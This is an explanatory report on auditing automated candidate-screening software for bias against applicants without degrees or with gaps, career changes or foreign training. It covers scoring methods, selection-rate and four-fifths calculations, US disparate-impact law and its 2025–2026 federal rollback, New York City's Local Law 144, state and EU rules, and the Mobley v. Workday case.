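# Auditing automated candidate screening for bias against applicants without conventional credentials

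## How automated screening works and whom it calls non-traditional

Automated candidate screening uses software to filter, score, rank or recommend job applicants before or alongside human review. Employers turned to it because online advertising brings in more résumés than recruiters can read. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (2025) treats matching résumés by hand as no longer feasible in technology hiring, where résumé matching is typically the first stage of evaluation. Some deployments process about one résumé per second, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a review of AI hiring tools.

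A bias audit is a documented test of whether a screening tool treats groups of applicants differently or yields different outcomes for them. The groups are usually men and women, or racial and ethnic groups. Non-traditional applicants are people who lack the usual credentials for the job, such as a degree, an unbroken work history, domestic qualifications, or earlier jobs in the same field. An audit for these applicants has to test separately whether the tool disadvantages them and whether, by doing so, it disadvantages a group that the law protects. A tool can do the first without the second, and the data needed to answer one question are often not enough to answer the other.

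### One application, stage by stage

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted screening into parsing, representation, scoring, shortlisting and a final human decision. Applicants fill out a form before any of these stages. Suppose a woman without a degree applies for a job as a data analyst after eight years as an army supply sergeant, a six-month coding bootcamp and two years at home caring for a parent.

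An application form can reject an applicant before any scoring through a knockout rule, a fixed condition such as holding a bachelor's degree. In Workable's hiring software, an employer attaches the rule to a yes/no question, and a single "No" disqualifies the applicant, who still receives the ordinary confirmation email. Freshteam, another vendor, can automatically reject applicants based on years of experience, notice period, visa status and minimum age. SAP's recruiting software can create an application record and disqualify the applicant in the same step. A person writes each of these rules, but nobody has to look at the applications they reject.

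Not every question on a form works like this, and an auditor cannot tell from the form alone which ones do. Auburn University's guidance to its hiring staff distinguished knockout questions, which decide whether anyone sees the application, from supplemental questions, which only inform the hiring manager. According to Sprout's documentation, marking an answer as "disqualifying" only flags it on the applicant's profile; automatic rejection is a separate setting. So the auditor needs the configuration for each job as well as the list of questions. Kula's *Knockout questions* explains that Kula's software checks the rules in order, stops at the first one that an applicant fully matches, and records that rule's name. If a degree rule is third in the list, the log will undercount the people that rule would have rejected, because earlier rules have already removed some of them.

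Suppose this employer asks no knockout question about degrees. The sergeant's résumé goes to a parser, which turns the free-form document into structured data. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) describe the parser at Eightfold, the hiring-software company where they work. It removes name, location and contact details, sorts the remaining text into segments such as experience and education, and produces a clean list of skills ("Python", "Risk Models"). The parser rejects nobody, but whatever it fails to extract is missing from every later stage. Punzi and colleagues note that extraction remains difficult because résumés differ so much in layout and phrasing. An eight-year military record written in ranks and unit names could come out as a profile with little in it.

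Next the software scores the profile against the job description. The four common ways of doing this put the sergeant at risk for different reasons.

*Keyword matching* counts the words a résumé shares with the job advertisement. The usual weighting, TF–IDF, gives rare words more weight by multiplying the number of times a word occurs in a document by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If the advertisement asks for "forecasting" and her résumé says she "projected demand for spare parts", she gets no credit for it. If the advertisement mentions a bachelor's degree in statistics, those words are compared too, so even a mere preference for a degree can lower her score without a knockout rule. Punzi and colleagues consider keyword matching comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning.

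*Embedding similarity* can match a résumé to a job description even when they use different words. A language model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings, such as "projected demand" and "forecasting", are close together. The software then computes the cosine similarity of the résumé vector *a* and the job vector *b*, which is (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|) and equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. But nobody can tell directly from the score which words lowered it.

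*A trained classifier* learns from past hiring. Eightfold's Match Score, for example, was trained on hiring data to score each candidate-job pair from 1 to 5. Such a model picks up the preferences of past recruiters. If they seldom advanced people without degrees, and the training data include education, the model can learn to do the same without anyone writing such a rule.

*A language model* can also read the résumé and the job description and return a score directly. Anzenberg and colleagues gave several general-purpose models a prompt with six criteria, including how long and how recently the candidate had held relevant roles (with more weight on recent experience), whether past job titles matched, and whether degrees and certifications met the job's minimum. The sergeant would do badly on all of these. They also told the models not to judge candidates by nationality, disability, religion,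 sexuality, gender, family status or race. But because the prompt gave more weight to recent experience, she could still lose points for two years spent caring for a parent.

Real systems combine these methods. Three researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025), in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, traced one recruitment firm's matching tool by interviewing two recruiters and a developer. The tool computes a semantic similarity score s₁ and a rule-based score s₂, takes a weighted sum, and multiplies it by a factor m for the candidate's distance from the employer:

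score = m × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)

The tool then shows the recruiter the top candidates in order, without their scores. An applicant can therefore be overlooked without meeting any rejection rule. If the list stops at 50, the recruiter may never see candidate 51, whose score might be almost identical to candidate 50's. The recruiters whom Brännström and colleagues interviewed thought of the tool as a search aid, while the developers thought of it as a ranking. The recruiters also did not know that the tool discarded the job description they had typed in whenever the client had supplied one.

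Punzi and colleagues describe the final decision as remaining with human professionals, which is true for shortlisted applicants, but some products can also reject applicants automatically based on their score. Kula, for example, has a separate automatic path for rejection by AI score, with its own email settings. Recruiters also have considerable freedom. In the hiring process that *Better Together* (2025) studied, they saw a keyword-based résumé score beside the application materials and had no fixed decision rule or rubric. An audit of the software alone will miss how recruiters use the score.

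Automated screening does not necessarily hurt unusual candidates. In a Swedish study, Brännström and colleagues listed the exclusion of people with non-standard CVs as one of four harms to look for, and found no way for the matching tool itself to cause it. The tool did not record dates, so it could not penalise a gap. It extracted job titles but not the names of schools or employers, so an obscure college could not count against anyone. A varied career gave a candidate more chances of a match. Recruiters and clients could still exclude these candidates. The researchers reasoned from the tool's design, based on three interviews, and did not measure outcomes. Their argument is also weaker for career changers than for people with gaps, because the tool uses job titles in scoring and a sergeant's titles may be very different from an analyst's.

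### Who counts as non-traditional

Whether an applicant counts as non-traditional depends on the job. An electrician without a bachelor's degree has an ordinary background for that trade, but may not have one for a job as a project manager. In practice, an applicant becomes non-traditional when some condition in the pipeline relies on a history that she does not have. The table lists the main types of non-traditional applicant and the points at which the mechanisms above could remove each.

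| Type | What the application shows | Where the pipeline can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | Work experience, perhaps some college | Degree question on the form; education criterion in scoring |
| Bootcamp or apprenticeship | A certificate in place of a degree | Parser that does not recognise the certificate; education criterion |
| Military experience | Ranks and service job titles | Keyword and job-title matching |
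| Career change | Skills from another field | Job-title matching; rule on years of experience |
| Gap for caregiving or illness | Months or years without a job | Weight on recent experience; rule on years of experience |
| Foreign qualification | Unfamiliar degree names and institutions | Parser; degree question worded for domestic degrees |
| Criminal record | Often nothing on the résumé, but an answer on the form | Conviction question |

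Some of these conditions come ready-made, such as the question on felony convictions in Sprout's list of standard questions. The United States now has less federal guidance on this practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

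The best current headcount is for workers without a degree. Opportunity@Work's *State of the Paper Ceiling 2026* (2026) puts the number of US workers "skilled through alternative routes" at more than 75 million. Papia Debroy, who led research at the organisation, defined them in testimony to Congress as workers with a high-school diploma, no bachelor's degree and valuable skills, and put their number at over 70 million (Debroy, 2023). *A (work)force to be reckoned with*, a page from Tear the Paper Ceiling, a campaign on these workers' behalf, describes them as half the workforce, with skills learned through military service, community college, training programs, unfinished degrees and, most commonly, experience on the job.

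The 75 million figure needs some care because Opportunity@Work is a nonprofit that campaigns for hiring by skill, and its own publications differ, with a June 2026 article still giving "more than 70 million". More important for an auditor, the figure counts workers, not applicants for a particular job. Many of these workers are in occupations where nobody expects a degree. The figure shows how many people a degree rule could affect if employers applied it everywhere.

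It also overlaps with several of the other types. A veteran, a former apprentice and a bootcamp graduate are all among the 75 million if they have a diploma but no bachelor's degree, and they leave the group if they later finish one. Official counts of veterans or foreign-born workers do not show how many lack conventional credentials, since many hold ordinary domestic degrees. Career gaps are even harder to count, because a gap matters only when a particular employer's software looks for one. Adding up the types would count many people more than once, since someone like the sergeant in the example belongs to five of the seven.

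### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Auditors compare groups by selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes or recommends. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

The four-fifths rule, from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, is the US rule of thumb for interpreting this number. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended (EEOC, 2024). A ratio of exactly 0.8 just meets the threshold. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

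One applicant should not make that much difference, and the guidelines allow for this. A larger difference may not count when it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count when it is both statistically and practically significant. In the example, a standard test of two proportions gives a z-value of about 1.4, well below the conventional 1.96, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but z rises to about 4.5 and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

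The impact ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. Anzenberg and colleagues counted a candidate as selected when the score reached the median, which passes half the pool or more. Real shortlists are often far shorter. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average 0.3 standard deviations lower. A cutoff that passes half of the higher group passes 38% of the lower one, for a ratio of 0.76. With the same scores, a cutoff that passes only the top 5% of the higher group passes about 2.6% of the lower one, and the ratio falls to about 0.52. An impact ratio at the median can therefore understate the disparity when employers use the tool to pick ten people from a thousand.

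The rule's official standing is changing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the guidelines had gone to the White House. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reported that the commission voted 2–1 to rescind them on 8 December 2026, leaving liability for disparate impact in place. The rule's calculation describes outcomes equally well whether or not the rule is in force.

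### Credential status and protected status

US law recognises two relevant kinds of discrimination. Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by setting the software to reject women. Disparate impact is the legal claim that a neutral practice with adverse impact is unlawful, even without intent, unless the practice is job-related and necessary. A degree requirement mentions no protected group, so challenges to it normally allege disparate impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the Civil Rights Act's existing requirements may apply to adverse impact from selection tools that use AI.

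Both claims need a protected group. People without degrees are not one, and neither, in general, are career changers or bootcamp graduates. A rule that rejects them raises a disparate-impact question only if it rejects a larger share of, say, one race or one sex. The 1978 guidelines call for employers to keep data on impact by sex and by listed racial and ethnic groups, but not by education, employment gaps or training. The guidelines also do not cover age or disability, which fall under other statutes.

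Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 300 of each hold a bachelor's degree. A knockout rule rejects the 400 people without one, and a scoring model then passes 150 of the remaining men and 150 of the remaining women. The selection rate is 30% for both sexes, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the same applicants are grouped by credential, the ratio is zero, because the tool passed 300 of the 600 people with degrees and none of the 400 without.

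Differences in degree-holding between groups do not necessarily reveal the problem either. If the scoring model treats all degree-holders alike, each group's selection rate is the share of its applicants with degrees times a common pass rate, which cancels out of the impact ratio. If 60% of one racial group's applicants hold degrees and 50% of another's do, the ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule. It would fail only if the second group's share dropped below 48%. The calculation also leaves out people who saw the degree requirement and never applied.

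This is harder to detect because audits often cover only the scoring model. Such an audit calculates its rates from the 600 people who reached the model and leaves out the 400 whom the form rejected. Detection is also harder because, under the guidelines' "bottom line" provision, agencies do not usually expect an employer to examine the separate parts of a selection process that shows no adverse impact as a whole.

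Eightfold's otherwise careful study has the same gap. Anzenberg and colleagues tested the company's own product, Match Score, and nine general-purpose language models on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. The lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957 for Match Score and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the language models. A vendor is evaluating its own product here, and the language models have since been superseded, but the method is explicit and the sample is large. The parser extracted education, and the language models' prompt included it in the scoring. Yet the study reports ratios only by sex, by race and by the two combined, so a reader cannot tell how often any of the ten systems passed candidates without degrees compared with graduates.

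## What the law asks an audit to show

Disparate impact law began with a case about credential requirements. Duke Power's plant at Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. In 1965 the company dropped that restriction but required a high-school diploma for transfer out of the labor department. New hires for the other departments also had to pass two general aptitude tests. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held, without dissent, that these requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Court did not need to find that the company intended to exclude anyone.

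The Court relied partly on the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school and 12% of Black men had. A modern audit would report this as an impact ratio of 0.35. The company had no study connecting the diploma to performance, and white employees without diplomas who had joined the better departments before the rule were working satisfactorily and winning promotions.

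Willie Griggs and his co-workers won because the diploma requirement excluded Black workers at a higher rate. A white man without a diploma faced the same requirement and had no claim against it, although he would benefit if the company dropped it.

### The three steps

Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A case has three steps, and an audit needs to provide different evidence for each.

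The plaintiff first has to show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. If a form rejects people without degrees and a model then scores the rest, the plaintiff normally has to show which of the two caused the disparity. The statute makes an exception when the parts of a process cannot be separated for analysis, which may apply to a model that combines education with fifty other features into one score. The exception fits a degree question badly, because the employer can count the applicants the question rejected. That count is less reliable if the log records only the first rule each applicant failed, as Kula's does.

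An employer cannot defend a step that disproportionately screens out one group by pointing to a balanced final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion and 80% of white candidates passed a written test, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still voted five to four to let the Black candidates who had failed the test bring their claim. The "bottom line" provision in the Uniform Guidelines therefore gave employers no protection in court. An audit that computes rates only at the end can miss the practice that a plaintiff would challenge.

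If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), by the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is lawful only if the job needs it. The same test applies to a degree requirement, though its connection to the work is usually less obvious. Because the employer must justify the practice for the position in question, evidence about accountants does little to support a rule applied to data analysts.

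Even a justified practice can be unlawful if the plaintiff identifies an alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's purpose, and the employer refuses to adopt it. For the analyst's job, that might be a work-sample test offered to everyone, or four years of relevant experience accepted in place of the degree. Few audits test alternatives, although software makes this fairly easy. An employer can rerun last year's applications with the degree rule switched off and see who would have advanced.

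The statutes on age and disability set different tests. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age, an easier standard than business necessity. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have also held that only employees, not rejected applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the act. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers qualification standards that screen out an individual with a disability, as well as those that screen out a group. Someone rejected for a two-year employment gap caused by cancer treatment may therefore have a claim without evidence about selection rates, and an audit based on group averages would not detect it.

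### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In February 2026 its chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that they were not, and included the Uniform Guidelines among the faulty interpretations.

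In arguing for the change, the Justice Department quoted the executive order's complaint that the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Employers who fear that presumption, the argument goes, have a reason to hire by race until their numbers look safe, which Title VII forbids. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this conflict in 2009 in a concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about a city that threw out a promotion test because of its racial results. The 2026 opinion also draws on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision that narrowed liability based on results under voting-rights law, as SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* reported.

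Defenders of the doctrine can reply that the statute contains no such presumption. An employer whose practice produces an unequal result only has to justify it, and under another provision of Title VII, employers need not give preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. An employer with a degree rule can show that the job needs a degree or drop the rule for everyone, and neither response involves choosing anyone by race. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, objected to the new enforcement policy partly because AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases". Such biases can be unintentional, so a law limited to intentional discrimination would not cover many of them.

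The incentive argument is stronger against the four-fifths rule than against the doctrine as a whole. A threshold of 0.8 gives employers a number to hit, and a careless or cynical employer can hit it by adjusting scores. The argument is much weaker against a demand that employers show a requirement predicts performance. Even the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, kept that demand when it removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations in July 2026. It preserved the requirement that employment practices be job-related and rest on sound job analysis.

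WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted to rescind the guidelines on 8 December, at the meeting where it also ended annual demographic reporting by large employers. The vote came slightly late, since the commission's July schedule had a final rule due in November 2026 and effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The outcome was predictable because the commission had two Republican members and one Democrat. Obligations change only when a final rule appears in the Federal Register with an effective date. The duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity was on a separate track, which requires public comment first. The commission noted in its agenda that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

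Another item on that agenda affects applicants trained abroad more directly than the four-fifths rule does. The commission planned to rescind its 1980 guidelines on national-origin discrimination in July 2026. Among the practices the commission would investigate carefully, the guidelines list education requirements that deny someone a job because of foreign training, though most commentary has been about their treatment of English-only workplace rules. Few federal texts name any type of non-traditional applicant. Without the guidelines, a foreign-trained engineer could still claim national-origin discrimination under Title VII, but would have to make the argument without the agency's guidance.

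### What private plaintiffs can still do

The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM that the opinion changes the federal government's posture but that private plaintiffs can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws.

Suing has become harder in practice. A rejected applicant must still first file a charge with the EEOC, generally within 180 days, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law. The commission could once have used its investigative powers to find out which rule excluded her and how many others it excluded. Now she has to find this out through a lawsuit, and she needs some idea of what the software did to file a plausible complaint. If she wins, she can get back pay and an order to change the practice, but not compensatory or punitive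 damages, which Title VII reserves for intentional discrimination. Crowell & Moring also expect employers to use the Justice Department's constitutional arguments in their defense, so a case about a degree rule could end up deciding whether disparate-impact doctrine survives.

Rescinding the guidelines also takes away a safe harbor for employers, according to an article in National Law Review. The guidelines described how to validate a selection procedure, meaning how to gather evidence that it measures ability to do the job, and courts had long accepted that method as the way to prove business necessity. It is unclear whether judges will still find the method persuasive. The same article warns employers against discarding validation records, which may be their best defense.

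The four-fifths rule has never bound judges. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a challenge to a hair test for drugs, nearly all police officers of both races passed, so the impact ratio was well above 0.8. The First Circuit still found a prima facie case of disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant over several years of tests. An auditor who reports only whether the ratio clears 0.8 leaves out statistical significance, the basis for the court's finding.

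National Law Review also advises employers to run their analyses through lawyers so that attorney-client privilege protects the results. This is sensible for one company, but it means many of the most candid audits will never reach applicants or researchers. Public evidence then depends on laws that require publication, the best known of which is New York City's.

### New York City's Local Law 144

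New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer need not offer one.

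The audit mostly compares selection rates. For a tool that selects or categorizes people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives a score, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This is close to the method Anzenberg and colleagues used at Eightfold, and it has the same weakness when the real shortlist is short. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The required calculation does not cover age, disability, education or employment gaps.

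Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Publishing it would, however, give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under Title VII.

Two definitions determine whether the law covers a tool, and both leave out much of what happens to non-traditional applicants. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters see a score next to the résumé, with no fixed rule for using it, can decide that its tool is not covered. The output must also come from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, which the rules define as techniques in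 which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs or their relative importance. Because a person decides what a knockout question looks for, one that rejects everyone without a bachelor's degree seems to be outside the law, even if it rejects far more people than the model that comes after it.

An employer that screens applicants with both a degree question and an AI score could therefore audit only the score, leave out everyone the question had rejected, and publish an accurate summary with an impact ratio near 1.0 for every group.

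Enforcement has been weak even within these limits. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible, reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies for an audit published in December 2025 and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two in the two years after enforcement began. Part of the reason was that complaints often didn't get through. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to 311, the city's helpline, three-quarters of them never reached the agency. Few people would have complained anyway, because an applicant who gets an ordinary rejection email usually doesn't know that software was involved.

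For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for documents a job-seeker could find. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Missing documents do not prove that an employer broke the law, because it may use no such tool or may have concluded that its tool is not covered. The employer makes that judgment alone and does not have to publish it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law.

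The penalties may also encourage employers not to publish their audits. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts separately, so fines can add up, but only if the city notices. An employer with a poor impact ratio has to weigh that uncertain fine against publishing results that a plaintiff's lawyer can download. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results, so their average is weak evidence about the tools in use.

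### Other states and the European Union

California has regulated the same tools through its ordinary discrimination law. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, confirm that the Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to automated decision systems, including those that screen résumés for particular terms. The act covers age and disability as well as race and sex. The rules require employers to keep the related data for four years. They don't require an audit, but they make anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or a defense, including how good and how recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results. A serious audit therefore helps an employer much more than a token one.

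An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, even unintentionally. Employers must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and may not use zip codes as a substitute for protected characteristics. Like California, Illinois requires no audit. Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further by requiring employers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments, but lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated replacing it. Anyone auditing a tool used in Colorado would need to check which version of the law now applies.

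The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The company that builds such software must examine its training data for possible bias, document how it works, and design it so people can oversee it. Employers who use it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor it and inform candidates. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them to December 2027. The act's preamble excludes systems based only on rules that people have written, so the act probably doesn't cover a plain degree filter, much as in New York.

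European data-protection law fills part of that gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. It applies whether or not the person belongs to a protected group, and it covers software with hand-written rules as well as software that learned its rules. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow could also count. An applicant without a degree can therefore use Article 22 to ask for a human to review the decision, but she cannot use it to challenge the degree requirement once a human has applied it.

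| Law | Is an audit required? | Groups covered | Does it reach a degree rule written by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | No | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly and independent | Sex, race and ethnicity | Probably not |
| California's rules | No, but testing counts as evidence | Includes age and disability | Yes |
| Illinois's AI amendment | No | Classes protected by state law | Probably not; other parts of state law may |
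| EU AI Act | Provider must examine data for bias | Risks of prohibited discrimination generally | Probably not |

The newer AI-specific laws mostly don't cover the crudest way of rejecting people without degrees, which is a degree requirement on the application form. The law that grew out of *Griggs* covers it, though it doesn't mention software. An auditor who works only from the AI-specific laws will therefore tend to examine the model and overlook the form.

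### *Mobley v. Workday*

Most of these laws regulate employers, but one vendor's software may screen applicants for thousands of them. The central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in California, is whether the vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than a hundred jobs since 2017 with employers that used Workday's platform, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He has a fairly conventional background, including a bachelor's degree in finance from Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

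Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. But she let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote, such as a spreadsheet used to sort a list.

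That distinction matters for non-traditional applicants. If Workday's model learns that people with career gaps seldom get hired and ranks them lower, Workday is arguably taking part in the decision. If an employer writes a rule that rejects anyone without a degree and Workday's software applies it, the employer alone may be responsible. An applicant could be subject to both, and only the system's records would show which one led to her rejection.

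In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied an employment recommendation. Workday told the court that its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. The judge held that the applicants had enough in common, despite their different qualifications and the different jobs they sought, because Workday's recommendation system was allegedly a single policy applied to all of them. The decision was preliminary and made under a lenient standard, and Workday can ask the court to revisit it with fuller evidence. Neither this decision nor the 2024 ruling found that the software discriminated against anyone.

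Workday made further filings in November 2026, and the court has set a hearing for March 2027. If the collective survives, its members will have to show what Workday's tools did across many employers, each with its own settings. That will mean separating the effect of Workday's scoring from the effect of each employer's rules, using applicant-level records from every stage.

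## Finding the variables that stand in for protected groups

To separate a vendor's scoring from an employer's rules, an auditor first needs a list of everything in the pipeline that can change an applicant's outcome. Some of these will be proxy variables, features that are not protected characteristics but carry information about one. An applicant's graduation year, for example, indicates their approximate age.

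Computer scientists call deleting the protected characteristic from the data "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this approach fails because other features encode the same information. Sometimes one feature is enough, such as a first name. In other cases, several features that reveal little separately encode it in combination, so checking likely features one at a time will miss some proxies. Checking them individually is still the easiest place to start.

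### Listing every rule, field and input

Knockout rules are in the form's configuration for each job, parsed fields are in the parser's output, and model inputs are in documentation that the vendor may be reluctant to share. For the army sergeant applying to be a data analyst, the list of inputs might include questions about degrees and notice period, her job titles, their dates, her skills and her city. It should also include inputs the software calculates, such as "years of relevant experience", which don't appear on the form or the résumé. If a language model reads the whole résumé, every section is an input.

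The auditor records whether each item rejects applicants, changes their score or only appears on the recruiter's screen. Recording who added the item and why also helps, because many rules are left over from earlier hiring rounds.

The best-known evidence on what employers put into these rules comes from a survey in early 2020. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a joint project of Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, reports responses from more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. When advertising a middle-skill job, one that needs more than high school but less than a four-year degree, 72% of employers reused the old advertisement or changed it slightly, so requirements accumulated. Of the employers asked about their filters, 48% filtered middle-skill candidates by whether they had an employment gap of more than six months.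 Among the executives, 94% agreed that their process rejected qualified middle-skill candidates who did not match the job description exactly.

Joseph Fuller, the lead author, told WorkingNation, a news site about jobs, that almost half of US employers use a gap filter. But only employers that already used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates were asked about the filter. About 63% of the employers had such software, and 94% of those used it to filter or rank middle-skill candidates. If the 48% applies to that group, about 28% of all surveyed employers had a gap filter (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48). The survey predates the pandemic, which left gaps in millions of work histories, and screening by language models.

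Fuller also described the degree filter to WorkingNation as a yes/no rule that excludes anyone without a degree. Later evidence on degree requirements mostly concerns job advertisements. *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, followed positions whose employers had dropped the requirement. The share of hires without degrees rose by only about 3.5 percentage points in those positions. Few positions had changed, so the extra opportunities amounted to fewer than one in 700 of the year's hires. An advertisement that no longer mentions a degree is therefore weak evidence about the hiring process behind it. The application form may still ask about degrees, the screening model may have learned from earlier hires, or recruiters may keep choosing graduates.

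### Which group each feature tracks

The evidence for the usual proxies is uneven. For employment gaps, it mostly concerns causes. Fuller and colleagues list a difficult pregnancy, a dependent's illness, the applicant's own physical or mental health, and a military spouse's move. A filter that reads only dates cannot distinguish these from a year of leisure. The survey did not measure how much more often women or disabled people have gaps. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for October 2026 are consistent with women having more gaps, since their labor force participation was lower than men's at every level of education. Among graduates, it was 68.4% for women and 75.4% for men. But these figures include retired people, and they show who was out of the labor force in one month rather than gaps in job applicants' work histories.

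Graduation year is a strong proxy for age because most people who finish college do so in their early twenties. It works badly for some non-traditional applicants. A woman who just earned her degree at 45 looks 22 if the software considers only her graduation year, and a 50-year-old career changer with two years of relevant experience looks like a junior employee. Maximum-experience rules ("no more than seven years") tend to exclude people over 40, whom federal law protects from age discrimination, while minimum-experience rules mostly exclude younger people, who don't have that protection.

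The languages and foreign schools on a résumé can reveal an applicant's ethnicity and often national origin. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo et al., 2026) reports that, in an experiment with synthetic Singaporean résumés, a list of spoken languages was enough for a language model to identify a candidate's intended ethnicity almost perfectly. A foreign degree is less certain evidence because some Americans study abroad.

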